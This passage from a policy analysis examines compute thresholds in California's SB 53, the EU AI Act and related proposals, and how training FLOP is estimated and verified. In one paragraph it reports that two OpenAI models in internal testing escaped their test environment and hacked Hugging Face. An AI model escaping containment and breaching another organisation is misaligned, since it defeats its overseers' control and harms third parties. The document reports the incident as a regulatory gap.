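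The argument from speed does apply to rules about rates. Heim and Koessler note that the 2023 executive order also required reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity, measured in operations per second. If a regulator wanted to know how quickly such a cluster could train a model, the gap between peak and sustained FLOP/s would matter a great deal.

### Operations, chip-hours, cost and speed as legal tests

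Section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code sets out criteria for a good definition. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced companies. The department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. It must also consider whether developers can tell early on if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

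The table applies the practical criteria to training operations and to three other measures a legislator might choose.

| Measure | Known before training? | Simple to determine? | Verifiable by outsiders? | Used in similar laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Yes, from the planned parameters and tokens | Fairly, once the law says what to include | Partly; a cloud provider can set an upper limit | Yes |
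| Chip-hours | Roughly; depends on utilisation | For one type of chip | Yes, if the developer rents its chips | No |
| Cost | Roughly; depends on utilisation and prices | Only if the law fixes the prices | With access to accounts | New York dropped its version |
| Measured speed | No, because the model doesn't exist yet | No; depends on chip, software, batch and prompt | Only on an agreed test system | No |

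The number of chip-hours needed for the same number of operations depends on the chip and the number format. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 10²⁶ operations take about 223 million hours on Nvidia's A100 and 70 million on the H100. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's peak performance and cuts its total to 35 million hours. Chip-hours have the advantage of appearing on a bill, but a fair law would have to convert them between chips and number formats, and the natural common unit for that is an operation.

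Chip-hours are still useful for checking a developer's claim. Even at peak performance, an H100 working with dense 16-bit matrices would need 28 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. A cloud provider that rented a customer fewer H100-hours than that could confirm that the customer had not crossed California's threshold on those chips using 16-bit arithmetic. Heim and Koessler see this as a major advantage of compute over other metrics, because the provider doesn't need to know the model's design or training data. The check is incomplete if the developer owns its chips or splits a run among several providers.

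The cost of a given number of operations also varies. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million at $1.80 per H100-hour, a rental price they call "rather optimistic". Their figure implies that each chip sustains about 72% of its 16-bit peak. At 40%, the same run would cost $126 million. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, calculated cost using average cloud prices at the start of training. That removes the effect of private discounts, but an inefficient developer would still reach a cost threshold after fewer operations than an efficient one.

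Measured speed fails almost every criterion. In Qin's tests, the same dense model on the same chip produced 47 times as many tokens per second when serving 64 users as when serving one. Legislators would have to specify which rate counts as the model's speed, and on which chip and serving software. Even then, nobody could tell before training whether a model would be covered.

Operation counts work less well for identifying well-resourced developers, and they get worse at it as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $19 million in 2028. The $500 million revenue condition identifies these developers directly and doesn't depend on the price of computing. According to the California Assembly's analysis of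 SB 53, legislators raised it from $100 million in response to the bill's opponents.

Training compute is also harder to verify in practice than in principle. When a developer publishes neither its model's size nor its hardware use, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, so the estimate is not independent evidence of how capable the model is. A regulator with access to the developer's records does not have to rely on such estimates, but the public often does.

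### Whether training compute tracks capability

A threshold on operations could meet every practical requirement and still select the wrong models if training compute were a poor guide to what models can do. The evidence on speed does not bear on whether training compute is a good guide.

Heim and Koessler base their case for compute thresholds on a chain of correlations. More training compute goes with lower loss, lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. The link between compute and loss has the best support, including Kaplan and colleagues' finding that loss falls smoothly as compute grows. The link between loss and capability is weaker. Larger models have done worse on some tasks, and some abilities appear to jump while loss falls gradually. Risk depends on much besides capability, such as how many people want to misuse a model and how well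 society can withstand an attack. Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a "very crude proxy for risk".

Heim and Koessler still defend the compute threshold because they use it as a first filter. In their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the threshold notifies the regulator, evaluates what the model can do and assesses the risks. Those results, not the operation count, determine which safeguards the developer must keep. A few precautions, such as protecting the weights against theft, can start at the threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if they prove unnecessary. They also argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties.

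Cohere, a company that develops language models, made the opposite case in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), drawing on an essay by Sara Hooker, then the head of its research lab. The primer lists ways to improve a model without a matching increase in training compute, such as removing duplicates from the data, fine-tuning the model on instructions, letting it reason in steps and giving it tools. New architectures have also brought large gains. The risks depend partly on the training data, the setting in which people use the model and its developer's safety work. Cohere warns that a threshold could lead developers to keep their counts low instead of reducing risks, and could draw attention away from the harms that smaller models already cause.

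Some of Cohere's evidence concerns model size rather than training compute. The primer cites small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B. But a small model can take more compute to train than a large one if it learns from far more text. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. BLOOM, another large model in Cohere's comparisons, has 176 billion parameters, 22 times as many as Llama-3 8B, but it learned from only 366 billion tokens, so its training took about half as many operations.

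The comparison with Falcon, however, supports Cohere's argument. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it performed worse than a model released seven months later with a fifth of the training compute. Better data and methods can therefore outweigh a fivefold difference in operations in well under a year. The EU and US state thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so a fixed threshold can be out of date within a few years of adoption.

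#### Getting under the line

Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to game because, with a given design and training method, using less compute produces a less capable model. The Center for Data Innovation replies that developers can start from an already capable model and use distillation, quantization (storing weights in fewer bits), pruning or sparse upcycling, which turns a dense model into a mixture of experts.

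Not all of these methods avoid SB 53. The statute counts later modifications together with the original training run, so on its wording, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations stays above the threshold after a developer prunes half of its weights, even though it then uses fewer operations per token. Distillation is harder to deal with because the smaller model has its own training run, and the definition doesn't mention the operations used to train the larger one. New York's original text closed this gap, but the amended text reopened it. The EU AI Act comes closer to closing it because one of its recitals, which guide interpretation, says the total includes generating synthetic data for training.

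Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the large initial run, which is less than either law counts. Their reasons are that the scaling laws describe pre-training and that downstream developers fine-tune the same model many times. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as many operations as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Yet they cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model with 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and improvements worth a factor of ten could then match an unimproved model with 10²⁶, although its total count would barely increase.

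#### What a threshold is for

Both sides support their case with thresholds from other fields. Cohere points to low birth weight in infants and collision risk near airports, where the measured number is clearly and directly related to harm. Heim and Koessler point to US environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a contaminant leads to a fuller risk assessment, and to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with 45 million monthly users. The user threshold determines which platforms must be assessed and isn't meant to mark the point at which a platform becomes dangerous.

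Under current state law, crossing 10²⁶ operations mostly means that the developer has to publish and report. Cohere's evidence would be close to decisive if crossing that threshold meant that the model was too dangerous to release. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, presents the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy. If duties like these cover a harmless model, its developer spends some time and money complying. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because people outside the company might never examine it.

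### The dispute in late 2026

That error became a practical concern when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and a co-author of Kaplan's scaling-law paper, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Claude models are among the most capable in the world, so if he is right, California's threshold misses many of the models it was meant to cover.

The practical effect on Anthropic is smaller than it sounds, because SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The company's general duties, such as publishing a safety framework, would continue even if its other models fell below that threshold. The duties that apply to each new frontier model would not cover those smaller models. A developer that reached the same capability without ever crossing the threshold would have no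 duties as a frontier developer.

Anthropic (2026) had already proposed a lower figure in its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026. It recommended that federal obligations apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic added that dangerous models may need fewer operations over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

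David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to the proposed 10²⁵ FLOP threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that the threshold would burden smaller developers and favour rich laboratories that can absorb the expense. The article puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times the threshold.

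The 10²⁷ figure and McCandlish's statement can both be true if the largest training runs reach 10²⁷ FLOP and most released models are smaller. The gap that matters is then between the threshold and the released models. If highly capable Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, their training compute was less than ten times Anthropic's line, a much smaller gap than Sacks's comparison suggests.

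His point about smaller firms is a strong objection to a threshold of 10²⁵ operations used on its own. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of that size costs about $7 million, which many start-ups could afford. Under Anthropic's June proposal, though, a start-up with little revenue and a research budget under $1 billion would have no obligations, however large its model. The objection still has some force for medium-sized companies, because a developer with $600 million in revenue would have to pay for the same kinds of tests and reports as rivals with many times its revenue.

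Forecasts of the number of models also lend Sacks some support. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Even at 10²⁶, Epoch AI projects over 200 models by 2030 and warns that the threshold could become difficult to operate. But these are counts of models, and one company can release many. A revenue or spending condition keeps the number of regulated companies low even when there are many models.

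#### California's November review

On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for strengthening its AI safety laws, which the state's Government Operations Agency had prepared with four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces three sets of proposals:

- The state would set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
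- Companies would report more types of incident and prepare verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

None of these proposals changes the 10²⁶ line. But the announcement promises standards for "all AI developers", and a law that took those words literally would also apply below the line. The Department of Technology is responsible for formally reviewing the line. The November proposals are not yet law, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on them with the legislature from January.

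The choice of threshold would matter more if these laws granted stronger powers. Heim and Koessler's reasoning implies that a crude measure is enough to justify a duty to report, but that an order to shut down a model or stop developing it would need further evidence.

An incident in July had already exposed a gap in SB 53. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the hack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold", a phrase that could be mistaken for the compute threshold. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company then asked the state to make developers monitor frontier models for serious incidents while they are still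 in training or evaluation, and to count a breach of another organisation's security as such an incident. These requests suggest that the compute threshold was not the problem, since lowering it would not have added either rule.

### Other criteria and their costs

Testing what a model can do measures its risk more directly than counting operations does. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The main drawback is the loss of early notice, because a developer can test a model only once it exists. By then, someone could steal the weights, or the model could get out of its test environment, as OpenAI's did. Tests also go out of date quickly, and Heim and Koessler note that a developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without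 making the model much less capable. A thorough evaluation includes fine-tuning the model to bring out its full abilities, which is too expensive to require for every model on the market. The EU avoids part of this expense by using the operation count to select models and then letting their developers make arguments based on the models' capabilities.

Heim and Koessler also discuss effective compute, which adjusts the operation count for the efficiency of the training method. If a new method needs a third as many operations for the same result, a run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations counts as 1.2 × 10²⁶. This would keep the threshold from becoming outdated as methods improve. But the regulator would need a reliable figure for each developer's efficiency, and developers treat their training methods as trade secrets. Experts could disagree about that figure enough to change whether a model crosses the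 threshold.

A spending threshold tracks a developer's resources better than an operation count does, but its effect depends on prices and efficiency. SB 1047 would have covered some fine-tuned models if the fine-tuning passed a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million, adjusted for inflation. Inflation is a poor guide to the price of computing because consumer prices normally rise while the price of an operation falls. A fixed spending threshold therefore allows more operations every year, and each operation also produces more capability over time.

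Criteria for the developer as a whole avoid most of these measurement problems. Revenue and research spending appear in a company's accounts, and neither changes if the company distils its models or moves computing from training to answering questions. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, suggested annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists a valuation above $10 billion, over $1 billion in capital raised for AI and more than 500 AI employees, alongside financial criteria and the 10²⁶ operations threshold. It also has a separate requirement for the capability of the company's systems.

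Developer-level criteria can miss a small company with a powerful model. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a start-up could train a model with 10²⁶ operations for $70 million, far below any of the current revenue or spending thresholds. Under SB 53, the start-up would have to report critical incidents, because that duty depends only on the operation count, but it would not have to publish a safety framework until its revenue passed $500 million. Under Anthropic's proposal, it would have no duties at all, because a developer must meet both the compute and financial conditions to be covered.

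## Estimating how many operations a training run used

Developers rarely count the operations in a large training run directly. They estimate the total, either from the model's design or from the number of chips they used and how long those chips ran. The chip-based estimate depends on clock time, even though the thresholds count only operations, so a developer that misjudges how efficiently its chips worked can wrongly conclude that a model is above or below a legal threshold.

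An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes both methods. Developers may use either, or another method, if they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) specifies no estimation method or margin of error.

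### The two formulas

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

In the formula C = N × L × H × U, C is the training compute, N the number of chips (not parameters, as in 6 × N × D), L the duration in seconds, H the peak performance of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

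The architecture-based method multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in each forward and backward pass. For large dense transformers, the Commission accepts a common approximation that does not include time: C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the total number of operations, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.

Slow training doesn't in itself distort the hardware-based estimate. If poor software doubles the length of a run, it also halves the utilisation, so L × U stays the same. But if the developer assumes a typical utilisation instead of measuring it, the estimated total will be off by the same percentage as the assumed value.

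Suppose a developer runs 32,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. At a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP per second each, the chips would perform 32,000 × 7,776,000 × 989 trillion = 2.46 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run would use 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the 10²⁶ threshold in the three US states, and at 45% it would use 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over it.

Using the wrong peak figure can cause a larger error. Nvidia also advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 with 16-bit numbers, but that figure applies only to matrices with the two-in-four pattern of zeros. Combining it with a utilisation of 40% would double the estimate to 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Utilisation measured against the higher peak would be 20%, which would give the correct estimate. The Commission's example uses the dense figure of 989 trillion, but its instructions specify only the "peak theoretical performance".

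The 30% margin is wide compared with the gap between 40% and 45%. A developer that reports 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP meets the Commission's standard of accuracy if the true total is between 6.9 × 10²⁵ and 1.28 × 10²⁶. Near the EU's own threshold, a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still meet the standard. The annex doesn't require developers just below a threshold to round up.

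### What lowers utilisation in training

In a large run, each chip holds part of the model or works on part of the batch, and the chips have to exchange results at every step. If they spend 60% of each step multiplying matrices at 70% of peak performance, and the rest exchanging data or waiting, utilisation is 42%. Memory limits lower utilisation further. If the weights and intermediate results don't fit on a chip, the developer has to spread the model over more chips, which adds communication, or give each chip less work at a time.

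*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts utilisation in language model training at between 20% and 60%. It cites an estimate that chip failures every three hours reduced utilisation by only about 1% when Meta trained Llama 3.

Two model reports show how much it varies between phases. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the Italian company Engineering Group. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters built by further training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B.

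| Model and phase | Chip | Reported utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2, pre-training | A100 | 21% |
| EngGPT2, training on long texts | A100 | 14% |
| EngGPT2, mid-training | A100 | 8% |
| Thomson, further pre-training | B200 | 85% |
| Thomson, training on preferred answers | B200 | 66% |
| Thomson, reinforcement learning, stage 1 | B200 | 35% |
| Thomson, reinforcement learning, stage 2 | B200 | 56% |

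Ciarfaglia and colleagues attribute the 14% to longer sequences and less efficient parallel work, and the 8% to extra processing and masking that depended on the data. In post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, utilisation was below 10% because the model generates text one token at a time and the batches are small. Applying the pre-training value of 21% to the 4,000 chip-hours of post-training would have overstated its operations by a factor of 2.6.

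The choice of utilisation can determine whether this model's estimate exceeds the Commission's indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models. Its training took about 253,000 chip-hours. That gives 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP with the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its own examples, but only 5.7 × 10²² FLOP with the measured utilisation. Ciarfaglia and colleagues classify the model as general-purpose anyway.

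#### Three meanings of utilisation

Some training programs recompute intermediate results to save memory, and the 6 × P × D rule leaves out these extra operations. If a program recomputes all its intermediate results, each token takes 8 FLOP per parameter instead of 6. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the 6, while hardware FLOP utilisation counts all 8, so a run with a model FLOP utilisation of 40% has a hardware FLOP utilisation of 53%.

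The Commission lets developers leave out recomputed activations, so its formula should use 40%. SB 53 has no rule on this. In the example with 32,000 chips, the model's mathematics requires 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations (the nominal count), but with full recomputation the chips execute 1.3 × 10²⁶. Whether the run crosses California's threshold depends on which count applies. A developer could lower the executed count without changing the model by buying chips with more memory, which is a good reason to prefer the nominal count.

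Monitoring software uses "utilization" in yet another sense. Nvidia's standard tool reports "GPU utilization" as the share of time in which at least one kernel was running. A chip decoding for one user can score close to 100% by this measure while its arithmetic units are almost idle. The Commission asks for "GPU utilisation" without defining it, but its formula works only if the term means the share of peak FLOP/s achieved.

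Thomson's 85% is far above the usual range. That would make sense if it measures the share of time the chips were busy, but Chen, Parker and colleagues don't describe how they measured it. They took the values from training a smaller model and applied them to the large one. If the true figure for further pre-training was 40%, the large model's total would fall from 4.6 × 10²³ to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Both totals are far below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the uncertainty has no legal effect here, but it would matter for a run closer to the threshold.

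Utilisation also has to be averaged over the same hours as the duration. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the chip-hours for each phase of a model's training. The list leaves out discarded runs and retries, but its figure for training on long texts includes all the time the cluster was reserved, including startup and recovery. If a cluster is reserved for 100 hours and trains for 80 of them at 40% utilisation, its average utilisation over the 100 hours is 32%. Using 40% for all 100 hours would overstate the operations by a quarter.

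### Estimating from the model's design

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The two parameter counts give very different estimates:

- Active parameters: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Total parameters: 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion = 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

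The lower figure is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the higher one is six times the threshold. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the short formula only for dense models. For other designs, its general formula counts the operations performed in each pass, which means using the active parameters, as Erben and colleagues explicitly recommend.

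DeepSeek's chip-hours confirm that the higher figure is wrong. The company reported about 2.66 million hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800. Performing 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations in that time would have required each chip to sustain 6,200 trillion FLOP/s, about three times its peak even with 8-bit numbers. The lower figure requires 343 trillion FLOP/s, which is 35% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, so anyone estimating operations from hardware also has to state which peak the utilisation refers to.

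The factor of 6 is approximate. According to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, it typically falls between 5 and 8. For DeepSeek-V3, that range gives 2.7 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the factor were 8, the true count would be a third higher than an estimate that used 6, which is slightly outside the Commission's margin.

Attention over long texts is one reason the factor can exceed 6. The Commission tries to exclude such cases by limiting the short formula to models with far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context window. Practically every language model meets this condition, since even a window of 131,072 tokens puts the limit at only about 11,000 parameters. The Commission has probably confused parameters with the model's width, because Kaplan and colleagues, whom it cites for the formula, compared the number of tokens with twelve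 times the width.

The short formula's error was small for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest openly documented models. Meta used texts of 131,000 tokens for only about 5% of its training. Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%. A developer that trained mostly on long texts would need the detailed count.

#### How far apart the two methods are

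Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average for 23 models whose developers had published enough information. Whether a gap of that size exceeds the Commission's margin depends on which figure the developer reports. If one method gives 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the other gives 1.4 × 10²⁵, a developer who reports the lower figure is outside the margin, because the higher one is 40% above it, while a developer who reports the higher figure is within the margin, because the lower one is 29% below it.

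The study suggests that developers use both methods and report an average of the two estimates. Its main text recommends the geometric mean and its annex the harmonic mean, but the difference hardly matters. For estimates of 1.0 and 1.4, the two means are 1.18 and 1.17. If only one method is practical, the study favors the hardware-based one because that method is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design.

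Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers usually calculate model FLOP utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by 6 × P and dividing by the combined peak of all the chips. Putting this value into the hardware formula gives

N × L × H × (6 × P × D ÷ L) ÷ (N × H) = 6 × P × D

The number of chips, their peak speed and the duration of the run all cancel, so the two methods agree because they are the same calculation. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as counters on the chips.

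EngGPT2's 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens give 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, but the hardware-based estimate is 27% higher. Attention could account for some of the gap, as could chip-hours the utilisation average didn't cover.

### Which operations count

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For the 10²³ threshold, developers count only operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, they count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. SB 53 covers the original run and later modifications but gives little further detail.

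| Operations | EU, 10²⁵ line | California, 10²⁶ line |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data, even if discarded | Included | No explicit rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Excluded | No explicit rule |
| Training a teacher model for distillation, or a reward model | Excluded | No explicit rule |
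| Evaluations and failed experiments | Excluded | No explicit rule |
| Recomputed activations | Excluded | No explicit rule |
| Low-precision floating-point operations | Count in full | Included; no weighting |
| Integer operations | No explicit rule | Included |

These exclusions are hard to apply with the hardware-based method, because chip-hours and average utilisation don't separate recomputation from other work, or a training run from an evaluation on the same chips. For this reason, Erben and colleagues advise against excluding particular techniques. A developer that relies on chip records would have to run the excluded work on separate machines or estimate it from the model's design.

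If a developer starts from existing weights, the Commission also counts the operations that trained those weights. The Thomson Reuters total of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP leaves out the training of its base model, Qwen3.5-397B, which uses 17 billion parameters per token. If Alibaba trained the base model on 36 trillion tokens, the number Ciarfaglia and colleagues give for the earlier Qwen3, that training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times as many as Thomson Reuters added. The two together would still be below 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission has a separate test for companies that modify another developer's model, in which the size of the modification matters.

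California's SB 53, by contrast, counts a company that modifies a model as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. This applies even if the modified model is a frontier model.

#### Zeros and closed gates

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens, and 90% of the weights are zero throughout training. Counting every weight gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, while counting only the non-zero weights gives 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is far below it. If the software uses dense kernels, the chips perform the larger number of operations.

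Erben and colleagues would count only the non-zero weights. The Commission's general formula refers to operations performed, which could include multiplications by zero, and SB 53 leaves the question open too. Leaving out the zeros makes more sense if the count is meant to indicate capability, because multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result. The total also stays the same when the developer switches from a dense kernel to a sparse one. But a regulator who checks the figure against chip-hours would see ten times as much arithmetic as the developer reported, so the developer would have to document the sparsity.

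Operations in gated layers are harder to count in advance. The developer of a mixture-of-experts model normally knows the number of active parameters before training, but in a design like Choi's, the number of open gates varies with the input. The developer can forecast the average share of open gates, but has to record it during the run to get an accurate total. The total should also include the operations that compute the gates. If the software doesn't skip the closed units, the executed count can again be much higher than the nominal one.

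Partly frozen models require a different adjustment. A frozen weight is still used in the forward pass and to pass the error signal back to earlier layers, but the program doesn't compute a correction for it. Erben and colleagues therefore count 4 FLOP per token for each frozen weight instead of 6. Training only 1% of a model's weights can take about two-thirds as many operations as training all of them.

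#### Low precision and integers

The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues support this rule because they think precision makes little difference to capability when the number of operations is equal. They say, for example, that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

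Their estimate for BitNet, a design with one-bit weights, is less convincing because it treats a saving in energy as a reduction in operations. They suggest that the factor of 6 could fall as low as 0.16 for such models, a figure they get by dividing 6 by 38.3, the factor by which BitNet reduces the energy used for arithmetic. But BitNet replaces multiplications with additions, which are still operations, so turning every multiply-accumulate into one addition would at most halve the count. With a factor of 0.16, a run that would otherwise count as 10²⁶ FLOP would count as 2.7 × 10²⁴ and fall below the EU's threshold.

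The EU AI Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations, and the Commission's rule on precision doesn't mention integers. On a literal reading, a developer that used 8-bit integers for half of a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations would report only 7.5 × 10²⁴. California's law would count the whole run, because it includes both integer and floating-point operations.

#### Synthetic data

The Commission counts the forward passes used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, including those for samples the developer threw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the forward passes for all 100 count.

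Generating training data with a model can take more operations than training on it. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If a model keeps one in ten of the tokens it generates and then trains on them, each kept token takes 20 FLOP per parameter to produce and 6 to train on. For a model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion kept tokens, generation takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training takes 6 × 10²³.

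Erben and colleagues would exclude the operations used to generate synthetic data that another developer could reuse. They compare generating this data to collecting a dataset, which can happen long before training, and note that the same data would add nothing to the count if the developer bought it from someone else. Auditors would also struggle to tell which model produced a given text. But the Commission followed the Act's recital, which includes synthetic data generation in the count.

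Under the Commission's exception for public data, the developer in the example could reduce its total from 2.6 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²³ FLOP by publishing its trillion tokens, even though the model would not change. The Commission made the exception because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data, but that reason is weak for data they generated themselves.

#### Reinforcement-learning rollouts

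In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, called rollouts, and learns from the scores they receive. Generating a token and then training on it takes about 8 FLOP per parameter. Some methods also run a fixed copy of the model for comparison, which adds 2 more. In that case, a developer that counts only 6 × P × D would miss 40% of the operations.

Search can make the omission far larger. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself and explored many possible continuations before each move. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing a move took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took 10¹¹, so more than 99% of the computing went into generating the games. They would count all of it, because the games depended on the model's state at the time and would have been much less useful for training another model.

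The Commission's general rule covers rollouts for the 10²⁵ threshold, since they contribute to the model's capabilities, although the Commission doesn't mention them by name. It is less clear whether they count under the narrower definition for the 10²³ threshold, because generating an answer doesn't itself update any parameters. SB 53 includes "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers the rollouts as well as the updates.

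Chen, Parker and colleagues also counted the chips that ran other models to judge the rollouts. These judging models account for about 6% of Thomson's estimated operations, and reinforcement learning as a whole for 44%. These are the least certain parts of the estimate. The reported utilisation is 35% ± 16.5 percentage points for the first stage and 56% ± 19 for the second. If utilisation in each stage were at the low end of its range, the total would fall by 16%, which is still within the Commission's margin.

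Other post-training methods add little to the total. For Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, Erben and colleagues estimate that training on pairs of better and worse answers took 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model. They propose letting developers skip detailed records for techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total. They add that methods that use little compute can still improve specific abilities considerably, so a regulator might want to ask about them.

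### Checking a reported total

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the rules in three jurisdictions, including the EU and the US, and finds that all three rely on developers' own figures. None has an independent technical way to check the total or to detect a run that a developer hasn't declared.

Erben and colleagues suggest comparing several estimates for the same run. A regulator could compare the hardware-based figure with the architecture-based one, then with an estimate based on the electricity used or the model's benchmark scores. But estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues treat only a gap of more than tenfold as clear evidence of a breach. The EU and state thresholds are themselves tenfold apart. A dishonest developer could also adjust the inputs until the estimates agreed.

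Cloud providers' rental records are harder to fake, and they set an upper limit on the number of operations a customer could have used. A provider also knows whether fast links connected the chips, which helps distinguish a large training run from other work. Erben and colleagues note two obstacles for the EU: about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some cloud providers belong to the same company as the developer or work closely with it.

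A developer with its own data centre could misreport what its chips were doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its computing to serve customers and 20% for training, when the whole facility is working on one training run. The paper proposes that each chip add its own operations to those of any chip that sent it data, so that the running total is passed through the cluster along with the results. A log covering a million sources would take up about 30 MB.

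The log would also have to cover data from outside the cluster, because a developer could otherwise save the results of one run, load them into another as ordinary data and restart the count from zero. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for reliable on-chip monitoring did not yet exist. Even a perfect counter would count every executed operation, including recomputation and multiplications by zero, so a regulator applying the Commission's definition would still need the developer's records to work out what to subtract.

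## Rules on chips that count peak multiply-accumulates

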